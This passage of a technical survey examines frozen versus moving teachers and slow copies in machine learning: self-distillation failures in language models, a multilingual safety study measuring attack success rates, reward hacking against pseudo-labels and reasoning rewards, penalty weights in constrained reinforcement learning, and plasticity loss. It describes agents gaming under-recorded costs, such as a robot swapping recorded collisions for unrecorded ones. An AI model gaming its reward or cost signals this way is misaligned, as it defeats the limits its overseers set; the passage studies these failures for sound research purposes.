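In the safety study, the results got worse as the teacher's update rate rose. At a rate of 0.05, attacks succeeded more often against the trained model than against the untrained one (21.7%), and the trained model's general knowledge score fell below the original 64.7%. But on a second set of harmful requests, the slower averaged teachers did slightly better than the frozen one, with 6.7% of attacks succeeding instead of 7.6%.

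Qin and colleagues also count unusable answers as successful attacks. With a frozen teacher and a variant of their method that trained on the teacher's answers, 63.8% of attacks in Swahili counted as successful, but only 6.7% of the answers were unsafe, and the other successes were invalid answers. The rise to 35.5% at a rate of 0.05 may therefore partly reflect the model no longer writing coherently in some languages, as well as any weakening of its refusals.

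CANON's live teacher failed within five steps. By then every answer ran to the maximum length without giving a final result, and both the loss and its gradient were exactly zero. CANON skips any problem for which no attempt gives a readable answer, so the loss was probably zero because no training data remained. If so, the model couldn't have recovered by training longer.

### How a confident student makes a more confident teacher

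Kim and colleagues attribute the harm in mathematics to the loss of expressions of doubt. Models trained to reason at length often write "wait" or "maybe" and then reconsider a step, but they have less reason to when the prompt contains the solution. On 100 problems of medium difficulty, the DeepSeek model without the solution averaged 13,054 tokens and 182.5 uses of ten such words per answer. With the full solution in its prompt, it averaged 1,873 tokens and 8.8 uses.

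The student learns this confidence without having the solution that justified it. With a moving teacher, the effect can then build up:

1. The solution in its prompt makes the teacher less likely than the student to express doubt.
2. The student trains to match the teacher and expresses less doubt itself.
3. The EMA carries some of this change into the teacher's parameters.
4. The teacher, which still has a solution in its prompt, is now more confident than before, and the student trains to match it again.

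Kim and colleagues offer this loop as an interpretation of their results. Their word counts allow a rough estimate of how fast the loop could run. The solution reduced the frequency of the ten words from 14 to 4.7 per thousand tokens, to about a third. The estimate assumes that the solution always has this proportional effect, that the student fully matches the teacher at every step, and that the EMA averages the logarithm of the frequency.

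With a frozen teacher, the student's frequency then falls to 4.7 and stays there. With an averaged teacher, it falls after 100 steps to 1.6 at an update rate of 0.01, and to 0.02 at a rate of 0.05. With a live teacher, it falls to 0.02 in six steps. This is the same steady drift as in the linear model, although in practice it should weaken as the student has fewer doubts left to suppress.

Other experiments support the link between doubt and accuracy. Kim and colleagues fine-tuned the DeepSeek model on 800 answers that it had written with the solution in its prompt, and its AIME24 score fell from 54.8% to 20.2%. When fine-tuned instead on 800 answers written without the solution, it scored 51.0%. All the answers in both sets were correct, so wrong answers can't explain the difference.

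Length also differed between the two sets, but a further experiment tested the ten words directly by penalising them during GRPO training. The penalty made answers shorter and less accurate. Accuracy fell less than with SDPO, possibly because a model can express doubt in many other ways.

One AIME24 problem asks for the number of ways to fill a grid with six digits so that the rows and columns add up to given totals. The model trained with SDPO satisfied the condition on the rows but did not apply one on the columns, and answered 1,000. The model trained with GRPO kept checking its work and reached the correct answer, 45.

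Freezing the teacher stops the loop at step 3, but the student still makes one shift toward overconfidence, because the frozen teacher's probabilities already assume a solution. When Kim and colleagues cut the student's learning rate to a tenth, accuracy declined more slowly, but the model ended up reasoning the same way as it did at the original rate.

Even when a teacher's parameters are frozen, its outputs can change because its prompt may include solutions written by the student. Qwen3-8B's answers became much shorter at first, then somewhat longer. Kim and colleagues suggest that the shorter solutions, which had about 900 fewer tokens, gave the frozen teacher less help, so the teacher expressed more doubt and the student then did too. In this case, the changing prompt counteracted the drift.

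### Is the wanted behaviour new to the model?

One explanation for the conflicting results is that the teacher should be updated when the student is learning something new, and stay fixed when the starting model already has the desired behaviour. The researchers' own reasons fit this explanation. Shenfeld and colleagues found that the frozen teacher lagged too far behind the student. Qin and colleagues wanted to transfer safeguards that the model already had in English, and they suggest that updating the teacher may corrupt those safeguards.

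This is an inference from studies that also differ in their models, losses and learning rates, and some of the evidence doesn't fit. On the tool-use requests, the starting model already solved everything when given an example, so a frozen teacher had little left to learn about the correct answers. Task novelty doesn't explain SDPO's mixed results either. With its usual averaged teacher, SDPO did better than GRPO on chemistry questions but did badly on mathematics at the same update rate, although the starting models could already do some of both.

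Kim and colleagues suggest that difference comes from how varied the problems are. The 2,400 chemistry questions fall into only six main types, and the test questions are of the same types. The 14,000 mathematics problems are varied, and the tests use different ones. Expressions of doubt may mostly waste tokens on familiar problems, but on unfamiliar ones they give the model a chance to notice a mistake.

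In one experiment, Qwen3-8B was trained on between one and 512 mathematics problems, with the teacher frozen. With up to 128 problems, SDPO quickly reached high training scores and shortened answers by up to a factor of eight. With 512, its training score fell behind GRPO's. On problems outside the training set, SDPO lowered performance most when it had trained on the fewest problems, so high scores on a narrow training set can hide losses elsewhere.

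Studies also disagree about whether SDFT can teach a model new things. Shenfeld and colleagues used it to train Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on questions about 2025 natural disasters, which happened after the model's training data ended. Accuracy rose from 0% to 89%, compared with 80% for ordinary fine-tuning. But *Self-Distillation for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (Zhu, An and colleagues, 2026) reports that SDFT was not effective in domains new to the model. On tool use, which was partly familiar, SDFT lowered the accuracy of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct from 52.6% to 35.1%, while ordinary fine-tuning raised it to 66.0%.

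The teacher's prompt may account for part of this disagreement. In the test on disasters, the prompt contained both the article and the answer. Accuracy was 75% with only the article and lower still with only the answer. Zhu and colleagues describe SDFT's teacher as being given only the reference answer, which gives a model little to reason from when the facts are new.

Novelty could thus help explain why a frozen teacher sometimes limits a student's progress, but it explains much less about why a moving teacher goes wrong.

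### Which outside information limits the drift?

The other explanation is that updating the teacher is safe if every round of training adds independent information. CANON gets none after it receives the problems, and its live teacher collapsed almost at once. CANON's frozen version also gained little from extra rounds. A second round, with new solutions and a new snapshot of the model as teacher, raised its score on one set of competition problems from 76.5% to 77.4%, and a third lowered it to 76.4%. On a separate test of only 30 problems, a second round lowered the score from 41.7% to 38.8%, which could be chance.

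But outside information isn't sufficient. Shenfeld and colleagues gave the teacher an outside demonstration for every request, and training with a live teacher still diverged. The loss doesn't compare the student's answer with the demonstration directly, so the demonstration affects the student only through the targets the teacher produces from it. If the teacher gets worse at using demonstrations, it can produce bad targets even from a correct one.

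In Zhu and colleagues' version of the method, called *gold-conditioned distillation*, the student writes nothing during training. Teacher and student both predict each token of the reference answer from the correct tokens before it, so the student's mistakes never enter the context. The teacher is an EMA with an update rate of 0.01. Training was stable at rates up to 0.05 but collapsed at large rates. The reference answers may make a moving teacher safer, but the teacher still has to lag behind the student.

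Giving the teacher more information can do harm. Qin and colleagues gave their frozen teacher a correct refusal instead of the English request and reasoning instruction. With this teacher, 11.6% of attacks on Llama-3-8B-Instruct succeeded, compared with 2.0% with the usual one. The model's general-knowledge score also fell from 48.2% to 18.6%, whereas the usual teacher left it unchanged. They suspect that the student learned a shortcut from the leaked answer. In the mathematics experiments, too, the full solution did more damage than a shorter version without its reasoning.

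These results suggest a narrower explanation, that outside information limits drift only if it bears on the property that is drifting. A correct solution can keep the teacher's final answers right without limiting how confident they sound. An English translation of a harmful request helps the teacher recognise the danger, but doesn't test whether the model still knows general facts or can write Swahili. This is again an inference, and it agrees with the evidence on retrained reward models, where labels helped when they covered the policy's current exploits.

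A method for protecting private information offers some further support. *It Takes Two* (2026) trains assistants to disclose what a task requires and withhold the rest. The training data state which details an assistant may share, and the model writes reasons for each decision. One teacher's prompt contains the reasons for sharing and the other's contains the reasons for withholding, and the student trains to match both. The loss is

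λ·KL(student ‖ sharing teacher) + (1 − λ)·KL(student ‖ withholding teacher)

where λ sets the balance between them. With fixed teachers, the ideal student gives each next token a probability proportional to the first teacher's probability to the power λ times the second's to the power 1 − λ. At λ = 0.5, a token to which the teachers give 0.4 and 0.001 gets a weight of 0.02, while one to which both give 0.1 gets 0.1. The student therefore favours wording that both teachers accept.

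The method's formulas give both teachers the student's current parameters, yet the method combined usefulness with privacy better than reinforcement learning did. If training followed those formulas exactly, a live teacher need not collapse. The disclosure decisions may have helped prevent collapse, because they came from outside and bore directly on the behaviour being trained. Training only a small set of added weights at a low learning rate may have mattered as much.

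The evidence favours starting with a frozen teacher and updating it only if the student stops improving. The final score on the training task is not enough to judge the result. Damage showed up in the general-knowledge test in the safety study, and in answer length and performance on unfamiliar problems in the mathematics study.

### Slow copies inside the reward

Some methods use a slow copy to calculate an explicit reward. Co-rewarding, which Zizhuo Zhang and colleagues introduced in 2025, trains a model on mathematics problems without known answers. In one version, a slowly updated copy of the policy solves each problem several times, and its most common answer becomes a *pseudo-label*. The policy receives a reward for giving the same answer. If the policy supplied its own pseudo-labels, it could get the full reward by consistently giving a trivial answer, and the lag is meant to make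 this harder. But the copy still follows the policy, so if the policy settles on a wrong answer, the copy's most common answer can eventually change to match it, and the policy then receives a reward for the mistake.

RLP, a method that Ali Hatamizadeh and colleagues at Nvidia proposed in 2025, rewards a model for useful reasoning while it learns from ordinary text. Before predicting the next token, the model writes a short passage of reasoning. Its reward is

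log P(next token | text, reasoning) − log P_EMA(next token | text)

where the second probability comes from an EMA of the model that predicts without reasoning. If reasoning raises the probability of the correct token from 0.25 to 0.5, the reward is 0.69. The developers want this baseline recent enough for a fair comparison, but far enough behind the model to discourage reward hacking. A frozen baseline would become too easy to beat. If ordinary learning raised the model's probability from 0.25 to 0.4, a useless passage of reasoning would still earn 0.47. An averaged baseline removes this unearned reward as it catches up. RLP's copy can follow the model more safely than Co-rewarding's because it only estimates what the model can do without reasoning, while the text itself determines which token is correct.

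## Learned costs and penalty weights in constrained reinforcement learning

Like RLP, constrained reinforcement learning puts a moving number into the reward. Here the number is a penalty weight, and a fixed limit determines where it should settle. The designers give the agent one quantity to maximise and another to keep within bounds:

maximise J_R subject to J_C ≤ d

J_R is the expected total reward under the current policy, J_C is the expected total cost, and d is the limit. A robot vacuum cleaner might have to collect as much dirt as possible with at most 25 collisions per run. The usual method, *Lagrangian relaxation*, combines the two in a single score:

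L = J_R − λ·(J_C − d)

The policy tries to raise L, while a separate update changes the penalty weight λ in the direction that lowers it:

λ ← max(0, λ + η·(J_C − d))

Here η is the learning rate of λ. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* describes λ as a learned price, which rises when the cost is over budget and can fall when it is under. Training lowered the dirt penalty θ, by contrast, because that improved the robot's own score. The policy can lower λ only by having fewer collisions, or by having fewer of them recorded.

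### Why the penalty weight learns slowest

The critics (for reward and for cost), the policy and λ now learn together. Convergence proofs extend the two-timescale theorem to three step sizes that shrink at different speeds, such as 1/n^0.6 for the critics, 1/n^0.8 for the policy and 1/n for λ.

λ comes last because a collision count is informative about λ only once the policy has adapted to it. If λ has just risen to 1 and the robot still drives as it did at 0, the collisions show that the policy has not yet adapted, and the weight may already be high enough. The update is also simpler when the policy is already the best one for the current λ. By the *envelope theorem* of mathematical economics, a small change in λ then changes the best achievable L at the rate −(J_C − d), so the update needs only the excess cost and no forecast of how the policy will respond.

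Borkar (2005), in *An actor-critic algorithm for constrained markov decision processes*, used that theorem to analyse the method and proved that it converges as time goes to infinity when the cost is a long-run average and the critic stores a separate value for each state. According to Panda and Bhatnagar (2023), in *Finite-Time Analysis of Three-Timescale Constrained Actor-Critic and Constrained Natural Actor-Critic Algorithms*, this was the first actor-critic algorithm for constrained problems.

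In *Reward Constrained Policy Optimization*, Tessler, Mankowitz and Mannor (2018) allowed neural-network policies and more general constraints. Their method, RCPO, trains the policy and one critic on the penalised reward r − λc, where c is the per-step cost. They prove that the parameters converge with probability 1 to a fixed point if the step sizes have the right ratios, the noise is bounded and the parameters stay bounded.

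Convergence ensures that the final policy respects the limit only if every local minimum of the expected cost is within the limit. RCPO's critic learns a discounted version of the cost, so the local minima of that version must satisfy the original limit too. Tessler and colleagues give the example of a robot with a limit on its average motor torque. Using no torque satisfies the limit and minimises both versions of the cost. But if a vacuum cleaner has settled into a route with 30 collisions, which is over its limit, and every small change to the route adds more, a larger λ won't change the route. λ then rises to the maximum the designers set, and the collisions continue.

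The RCPO experiments also depart from the theorem. On the simulated robots, the policy's learning rate was twice the critic's, although the theorem requires the critic to learn faster. Each decay step multiplied the learning rate for λ by 0.999999999, so the rate fell by at most 0.1% over a run of a million samples. With a torque limit of 25%, RCPO finished within the limit on three of the six robots and exceeded it by up to 1.7 percentage points on the others.

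A fixed weight did much worse in some cases. At λ = 0.1, the two-legged HalfCheetah used only 13.9% torque and earned almost no reward, while the simulated humanoid used 28.5%, which was still over the limit. These results are a good argument for learning λ, even without a strict guarantee.

Panda and Bhatnagar later worked out how much data the three-rate method needs. For a critic that is linear in its parameters, the number of samples needed to bring the squared gradient of L below ε grows roughly as ε^−2.5, so making ε ten times smaller takes about 316 times as much data. Ordinary actor-critic learning has the same exponent, so the extra, slower rate doesn't worsen it.

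### How much violation a slow weight costs

None of these theorems requires the policies along the way to respect the limit. How far they exceed it in total follows from the update for λ. Adding up the updates, as Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods*, do, gives

λ after K updates = starting λ + η × (sum of the excess costs J_C − d)

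If λ starts at zero and settles at λ*, the total excess cost must therefore be

λ*/η

For λ* = 2, this is 200 units of cost at η = 0.01 and 2,000 at η = 0.001. The total is net, so updates with a cost below the limit subtract from it. The violations alone add up to at least λ*/η, however well the policy and the critics learn, because only excess cost raises λ.

Suppose the vacuum cleaner has 45 collisions per run when λ is zero, each unit of λ prevents 10 of them, and the policy adapts at once to changes in λ. It meets the limit of 25 at λ = 2. With η = 0.01, the excess over the limit starts at 20 collisions and shrinks by 10% per update, so it falls below one collision after 29 updates. With η = 0.001, it shrinks by 1% per update and takes 299 updates to fall below one.

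The slower rate does make the penalty about three times as steady. If random variation gives each collision count a standard deviation of 10, λ ends up fluctuating with a standard deviation of 0.23 at the faster rate and 0.07 at the slower one. But the slower rate also results in ten times the violation.

Starting λ closer to λ* would reduce the total, but designers rarely know λ*. Starting λ too high makes the agent overcautious, and Tessler and colleagues warn that a large penalty early in training can lead the agent to ignore the reward.

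### Overshoot and the PID controller

A real policy takes time to adapt. Suppose learning to collect dirt faster adds 0.2 collisions per update and each unit of λ removes 0.1 per update, so the two effects balance at λ = 2. If the robot starts exactly at its limit with λ at zero, collisions rise, and λ rises after them. Collisions peak when λ reaches 2, but they are still above the limit, so λ keeps growing. It reaches 4 by the time the robot is back at its limit. Collisions then fall well below the limit, which lowers λ, and the cycle repeats.

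Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, recognised this pattern from control engineering. An update that only accumulates past errors is an *integral controller*, and a badly tuned one lags a quarter of a cycle behind the quantity it controls. They saw oscillation or overshoot in most of the environments of Safety Gym, a set of simulated robot tasks with hazards. Their remedy was the standard proportional-integral-derivative (PID) controller:

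λ = max(0, K_P·Δ + K_I·I + K_D·max(0, rise in cost))

Δ is the present excess cost and I is the accumulated excess, which can't fall below zero. The proportional term K_P·Δ responds immediately and disappears as soon as the excess does. The derivative term responds to a rising cost before the cost reaches the limit. Setting K_P and K_D to zero gives the old method with η = K_I.

The table shows the effect of applying the proportional term to the vacuum cleaner, with K_P just large enough to prevent oscillation. The totals include only updates in which the robot exceeds its limit.

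| Update for λ | Rate (η or K_I) | Largest excess | Total excess after 1,000 updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accumulating only | 0.001 | 20 | about 8,000 |
| Accumulating only | 0.01 | 6.3 | about 2,000 |
| With K_P = 0.2 | 0.001 | 7.4 | about 2,000 |
| With K_P = 0.63 | 0.01 | 2.3 | about 200 |

The proportional term removes the repeated swings, but the totals in the last two rows are still λ*/K_I. When the cost stays at its limit, only the integral term is nonzero, so K_I times the accumulated excess must equal λ*.

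In this example a slower λ makes the overshoot worse. This appears to contradict the theorems because the example leaves out the settling that damps the swings in practice. Real policies tend to settle by themselves when λ is constant. If λ changes slowly enough compared with that settling, the oscillation disappears, but the cost stays too high for a long time.

Stooke and colleagues found the same dependence on the rate with a simulated four-legged robot. As they raised K_I, the swings in cost became smaller and shorter, then vanished. But at K_I = 0.1, λ jumped between extremes in response to noise, and the robot earned less reward. Adding the proportional term damped the swings at moderate rates and kept the reward high. They totaled the violations over training in four environments, and in all four the term lowered the total for every K_I below 0.1. In a further test, the derivative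 term removed the remaining overshoot.

*Saute RL* (2022), however, reports no significant difference between PID and the plain update, even after considerable tuning. On a task in which a simulated car drives to a goal, the average cost during training was 13.7 with PID and 16.7 without it. The worst 1% of episodes had costs above 83 with PID and above 64 without it.

Zhang and colleagues compared both with a newer controller, *active disturbance rejection control* (ADRC). It uses recent costs to estimate the effect of everything else on the cost, including noise and changes in the policy, and adjusts λ to cancel that effect. It also starts with a target near the current cost and gradually lowers it to d, which deliberately permits some early violation. The table shows the share of training in which the agent broke its limit, for four learning algorithms on two simulated driving tasks.

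| Algorithm and task | Accumulating only | PID | ADRC |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, CarPush | 68% | 62% | 42% |
| PPO, RacecarGoal | 81% | 72% | 47% |
| TRPO, CarPush | 55% | 45% | 29% |
| TRPO, RacecarGoal | 64% | 49% | 34% |
| DDPG, CarPush | 66% | 52% | 47% |
| DDPG, RacecarGoal | 71% | 72% | 68% |
| TD3, CarPush | 81% | 70% | 41% |
| TD3, RacecarGoal | 75% | 73% | 71% |

PID beat the plain update in seven of the eight comparisons, though often by less than the variation between runs, which reached 25 percentage points. ADRC did best throughout, but even in its best result, the agent broke the limit in 29% of training.

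Designers still often update λ slowly. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains a neural network to give each state its own λ. The network uses a tenth of the general learning rate and updates only every 200 steps. Such networks oscillated in training with the conventional update, so the method fits λ by supervised regression instead.

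### When the recorded cost is too low

All these controllers bring the recorded cost to the limit. If the record is too low by b, λ stops changing when

J_C − b = d, and so J_C = d + b

Suppose the vacuum cleaner's sensor misses five collisions per run. In the example where each unit of λ prevents 10 collisions, λ settles at 1.5 instead of 2, and the robot has 30 collisions per run but records only 25. Lowering the update rate η only makes λ take longer to reach the same wrong value, and a PID controller only reduces the oscillation along the way. In both cases λ stabilizes, but the robot continues to exceed its collision limit.

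The error b may also grow. If the sensor misses soft bumps, the policy can collect more dirt by replacing hard bumps with soft ones, and a larger λ increases the incentive to do so. The soft bumps would not be recorded, so λ would not respond to them.

An error in the cost critic is less serious if λ is updated from something other than the critic's estimates. RCPO and the PID method update λ from the costs of actual episodes. If the critic underestimates the cost of a dangerous action, the policy may respond too weakly, but λ keeps rising as long as the recorded cost is above the limit.

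Such errors can still cause violations during training. *Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration* (Gao, Ding and colleagues, 2025) compared critics' cost estimates with the average cost of 1,000 episodes under the current policy. The estimates were consistently too low, both with PID and with a method that has no λ. This is maximisation bias in reverse, because a policy trained to reduce cost favours actions whose costs the critic underestimates.

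MICE stores recent unsafe states and adds an extra cost, called an intrinsic cost, to states that resemble them. Unlike LeCun's intrinsic cost, this one changes during training. Its weight rises when the critic's estimates are below the costs of sampled episodes and falls when they are above. The critic's error approached zero, and MICE had fewer violations than the methods it was compared with. Replacing the extra cost with a constant of 3, 5 or 15 reduced performance, and there were more violations with 5 than with 3. A constant raises the critic's cost estimates everywhere without helping it distinguish dangerous states from safe ones.

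In *offline* reinforcement learning the agent trains only on stored data, so nobody can check a new policy's actual costs. *Don't Trade Off Safety* (2025) points out that a reward critic then only needs to rank actions correctly, whereas a cost critic that underestimates costs can make an unsafe policy look safe. Adding 5 to every reward estimate doesn't change which action the agent chooses, but subtracting 5 from every cost estimate makes a policy with 30 collisions appear to meet a limit of 25.

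The method trains several cost critics and estimates a policy's cost as their average plus k times their standard deviation. If the average is 22 collisions, the standard deviation is 2 and k = 2, the estimate is 26 and the policy fails the safety check. The check also excludes some safe policies. Like taking the minimum of two critics in TD3, it doesn't correct an error that all the critics share.

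## Shrinking step sizes as gradual freezing

The convergence proofs for the penalty weight λ, like those for actor-critic learning, use step sizes that shrink towards zero. A component with shrinking steps freezes gradually. This could let it learn early in training and change little afterwards, but how far it can still move depends on how fast the steps shrink, and what it preserves depends on when they become small.

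### The two Robbins-Monro conditions

Robbins and Monro (1951), in *A Stochastic Approximation Method*, asked how to find the setting at which an experiment gives a desired average result when every trial is noisy. Suppose the designers of a robot vacuum cleaner want the suction power x that picks up 90% of crumbs. Each test gives y = 1 if the robot picks up the crumb and y = 0 if it doesn't, and the designers then adjust the power:

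x ← x + a(n)·(0.9 − y)

A miss raises the power by 0.9·a(n) and a success lowers it by 0.1·a(n). The two balance when nine tests in ten succeed. Robbins and Monro proved that x converges to the right setting from any starting point if the step sizes a(n) meet two conditions:

Σ a(n) = ∞ and Σ a(n)² < ∞

The step sizes must have an infinite sum so that the method can reach the right setting from any starting point. If they added up to 10, the power could rise by at most 9 units in total, and a robot that started 12 units too low would never reach the right setting.

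The squared step sizes must also have a finite sum. At step n, a random error with variance σ² adds a(n)²·σ² to the variance of x. Because the squares have a finite sum, the total variance that later errors can add shrinks toward zero as the run goes on. Steps of 1/n meet both conditions, since their sum is infinite and their squares add up to about 1.64.

The theorem also assumes that the right answer is unique and fixed, and that the observations are bounded. It doesn't establish how fast the method converges. *Fast Compute for ML Optimization* (2026) warns that the right scale for the steps depends on the problem. The method diverges if the steps are too large and stagnates if they are too small.

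### Corrections and drift use the same steps

Step sizes with an infinite sum allow any amount of drift as well as any correction. For a component that nothing pulls back, the table shows how far it moves under a constant push of size 1 and how far it typically wanders under pure noise with a standard deviation of 1.

| Step size at update k | Moved by the push after 1,000 updates | After a million updates | Wandering under noise after a million updates |
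|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 (constant) | 10 | 10,000 | 10 |
| 1/k^0.6 | 38 | 626 | 2.3 |
| 1/k | 7.5 | 14.4 | 1.3 |
| 1/k² | 1.64 | 1.64 | 1.0 |

The schedules 1/k^0.6 and 1/k meet both conditions. They limit the wandering, but the push can move the component any distance if training continues long enough. Steps of 1/k² limit the drift to 1.64 units, but they can also stop the component short of the right answer. Suppose a reward model's score for some behaviour starts 10 too high. If update k removes a share 1/(k + 1) of the remaining error, the error is 0.01 after 1,000 updates. If update k instead removes a share 1/(k + 1)², the error never falls below 5.

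Designers therefore can't choose a schedule that allows every correction and also limits every drift. In practice the choice is less stark, because step sizes with an infinite sum can still add up extremely slowly. If training lowers the dirt penalty by 0.01/k at update k, a penalty of 1 takes about 10⁴³ updates to reach zero. But corrections of similar strength are also extremely slow. If each update removes a share 0.01/k of an error, halving the error takes about 10³⁰ updates.

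A restoring pull limits drift without an end to learning. *Extensions of Robbins-Siegmund Theorem with Applications in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) considers a quantity z that a pull of strength α draws towards zero while a constant push ξ moves it away:

z(n + 1) ≤ (1 − αa(n))·z(n) + ξa(n)

For any step sizes that meet the Robbins-Monro conditions, z ends up between 0 and ξ/α, as with the anchored slow copy in the linear model. But this guarantee fails for some kinds of noise. The same work constructs random shocks that make z unbounded with probability 1, even though the step sizes, 1/(n + 1)^0.75, meet both conditions.

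Shrinking steps also make a component slower to respond as training goes on. With steps of 1/n, an estimate is the plain average of all the observations so far. If the right answer jumps from 0 to 1 after 1,000 observations, the estimate takes another 1,000 to reach 0.5 and 9,000 to reach 0.9. If the jump comes after a million observations, it takes another million to reach 0.5. A critic has this problem for as long as its policy keeps improving.

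### A teacher whose momentum rises to 1

Averaged teachers often follow such a schedule. In BYOL, Grill and colleagues raised the teacher's momentum from 0.996 to 1 along a cosine curve:

m(k) = 1 − 0.004·(cos(πk/K) + 1)/2

Here k is the current step and K is the total number of steps. The momentum reaches 1 at the end, so the teacher stops moving, but this does not preserve the starting teacher. The weight on the starting teacher is the product of all the momenta, which becomes tiny long before the teacher stops. The update rate 1 − m averages 0.002, so over 100,000 steps the rates add up to 200 and the remaining weight is about e^(−200), or 10⁻⁸⁷.

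The finished teacher is a weighted average of the student's parameters, mostly from late in training. About half of the weight is on the last 13,000 steps, and 99% is on the last 24,000. If the student drifted at a steady speed throughout the run, the teacher has taken on 87% of that drift by the time it freezes.

The linear model gives a similar result when the student is tied to its teacher. With the same pull of 0.1 and push of 0.01, the slow copy of the dirt penalty would lose about 19 units before it froze, although the whole penalty was only 1.

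To keep half of the starting teacher over 100,000 steps, a cosine schedule would have to begin at a momentum of about 0.999986. The other half of the teacher would still come from the student as it changed during training. A finite sum of update rates limits the student's share of the teacher, but it limits how far the teacher moves only if the student's own movement is limited.

Designers of these schedules usually want the teacher to be steady at the end of training. *Towards Few-Annotation Learning for Object Detection* (2023) uses the same cosine shape so that the teacher converges in the last iterations, though it would converge just as well if the student were bad. The schedule doesn't always improve performance. *COSMOS* (2024), a method that trains on images and text, got better results with a fixed momentum than with a cosine schedule that ended at 1, and DINOv3 also kept its momentum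 constant.

### Choosing when to freeze

Choosing when to freeze a component means weighing the error left by too little training against the drift that builds up with further updates. For example, suppose a reward model's error from lack of training is e^(−t/1,000) after t updates, while a sustained push adds an error of 0.0001 per update. The total error is 0.66 if the model is frozen after 500 updates, falls to a minimum of 0.33 at about 2,300, and rises to 1.0 by 10,000. The best time to freeze comes before the drift is large, so designers who wait until they notice a problem will freeze too late.

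Developers also can't use the training loss to decide when to freeze a component if the training itself causes the drift, since the loss may keep improving as the component drifts. This happened with DINOv3's patch features, and its developers had to go back to a checkpoint from 800,000 steps earlier. BYOL's random teacher shows the opposite mistake of freezing a component before it has learned anything. Li and colleagues avoided both problems by training SALT's teacher on a separate task before freezing it. This also lets the teacher and student have different architectures, whereas an averaged teacher has to match its student parameter by parameter.

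Annealing the learning rate can freeze early mistakes even when no one has chosen a point at which to stop learning. *On the Occurence of Critical Learning Periods in Neural Networks* (2025) trained image classifiers on degraded data first and clean data later. The learning rate fell by 3% per pass through the data, so after 40 passes it was about 30% of its initial value. Networks that had started on degraded data ended up less accurate. Resetting the learning rate to its initial value when the clean data arrived greatly reduced this drop in accuracy, but restarting from a lower value made it worse. The reset eliminated the drop in a related test, *warm-starting*, in which a network trains on part of a dataset before it receives the rest.

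A learning rate can also shrink in effect while its nominal value stays the same. Lyle, Sokar and colleagues (2025), in *What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?*, use the *effective learning rate*, which compares the size of an update with the size of the weights. In a network whose output doesn't change when all its weights double, the effective rate under gradient descent is

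learning rate / (size of the weights)²

If the weights double in size during training, the effective learning rate falls to a quarter of its initial value, or to half with the Adam optimiser. A constant learning rate may therefore not be enough to keep a critic responsive.

Lyle and colleagues kept the weights at a fixed size and raised the learning rate again when new data arrived. They tested this on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, by training networks first on 10%, 50% or 100% of the pictures and then on all of them. The final accuracy no longer depended on the size of the first portion. A detector of sudden changes in the loss could also trigger the increase, so nobody had to signal when new data arrived.

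In reinforcement learning, raising the learning rate was riskier. DQN agents that made one update for every environment step, instead of one for every four, improved in several Atari games when the learning rate rose and fell in cycles, but training became unstable in others, such as Seaquest. Ten cycles followed by a constant low rate worked much better. A higher rate makes every update change a component more, including harmful updates, so a reward model would need trustworthy labels while its rate is high.

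### Can a network still learn after a long run?

Designers who postpone freezing may struggle to correct the component later by restarting its training, because a network that has trained for a long time may no longer learn well, even at a high learning rate. Researchers call this *loss of plasticity*. Unlike forgetting, it impairs the network's ability to learn something new.

In *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning*, Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2024) trained networks on thousands of small tasks, each requiring them to tell two kinds of ImageNet pictures apart. The tasks were equally hard on average. Accuracy reached up to 88% on early tasks, but by the 2,000th task the networks did little better than a linear classifier, and worse with some step sizes.

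In another of their experiments, a network learned to recognise five classes of picture, then ten, and so on up to 100, while still training on the old classes. The learning rate returned to its initial value each time new classes were added. Up to about 40 classes, the network did better than one trained from scratch on the same pictures. By the end it was 5% less accurate, so resetting the learning rate did not restore its ability to learn.

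The loss can also occur when the task never changes. A simulated four-legged robot was trained with PPO to walk on ground with constant friction. Its performance improved for about 3 million steps and then collapsed, and after 20 million steps the robot failed in every episode. The robot's changing behaviour may have contributed, because it changed the data the network learned from.

Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge (2026), in *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?*, looked for the same effect in language models with 5 million to 314 million parameters, excluding word embeddings. They trained the models on eight languages in turn, with 5 billion tokens of each at a time, and reset the optimiser and restarted the learning-rate schedule for each language. At intervals, they trained a copy of each model on Vietnamese, a ninth language, and measured how quickly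 it learned. Every model's speed at learning Vietnamese declined, either from the start or after first improving or staying about the same.

Larger models held out longer. The fitted number of language blocks before the decline was

T = 0.000013 × (number of parameters)^0.83

so doubling a model's size delays the decline by a factor of about 1.8. For a model with a billion parameters, the formula gives 360 blocks, or 1.8 trillion tokens, but this is an extrapolation to three times the largest model tested. The effect was also small enough that differences between the languages often hid it. Three of the smaller models declined even when they trained on a constant mixture of all eight languages.

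*Do Neural Networks Lose Plasticity in a Gradually Changing World?* (2026), however, finds less plasticity loss when the environment changes gradually, and points out that most studies switch tasks abruptly. A reward model might therefore stay trainable for longer if the policy changes slowly. But the results from the walking robot and the constant mixture of languages suggest that gradual change doesn't remove the problem.

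Dohare and colleagues restored plasticity with *continual backpropagation*, which replaces a few of the least-used units in the network with new random ones. In the experiment with 100 classes, it replaced about one unit in the last layer every 200 updates and completely removed the loss of plasticity. The outgoing weights of a new unit start at zero, so the unit doesn't affect the output until training changes them. For a designated component, the lasting ability to learn is useful, but it also means the component can keep drifting.

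A reward model loses plasticity through training, so a checkpoint saved at step 10,000 can learn as well a year later as when it was saved. Designers who expect to need corrections have a reason to keep early checkpoints, or to plan on retraining from scratch, instead of relying on the latest version.

### Frozen parameters on a moving encoder

Like LeCun's immutable cost, any frozen component can end up scoring something else if its inputs come from a network that is still learning. Suppose an encoder turns a picture of a room into two numbers, tidiness and brightness, and a frozen reward head uses the first number as its score. Further training of the encoder rotates the two numbers by an angle φ, so that the head now receives

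tidiness·cos φ + brightness·sin φ

At 90 degrees the score measures only brightness, although the encoder's other number still contains all the information about tidiness. If tidiness and brightness are independent and have equal variance, the correlation between the score and tidiness is 0.98 at 10 degrees, 0.71 at 45 and zero at 90.

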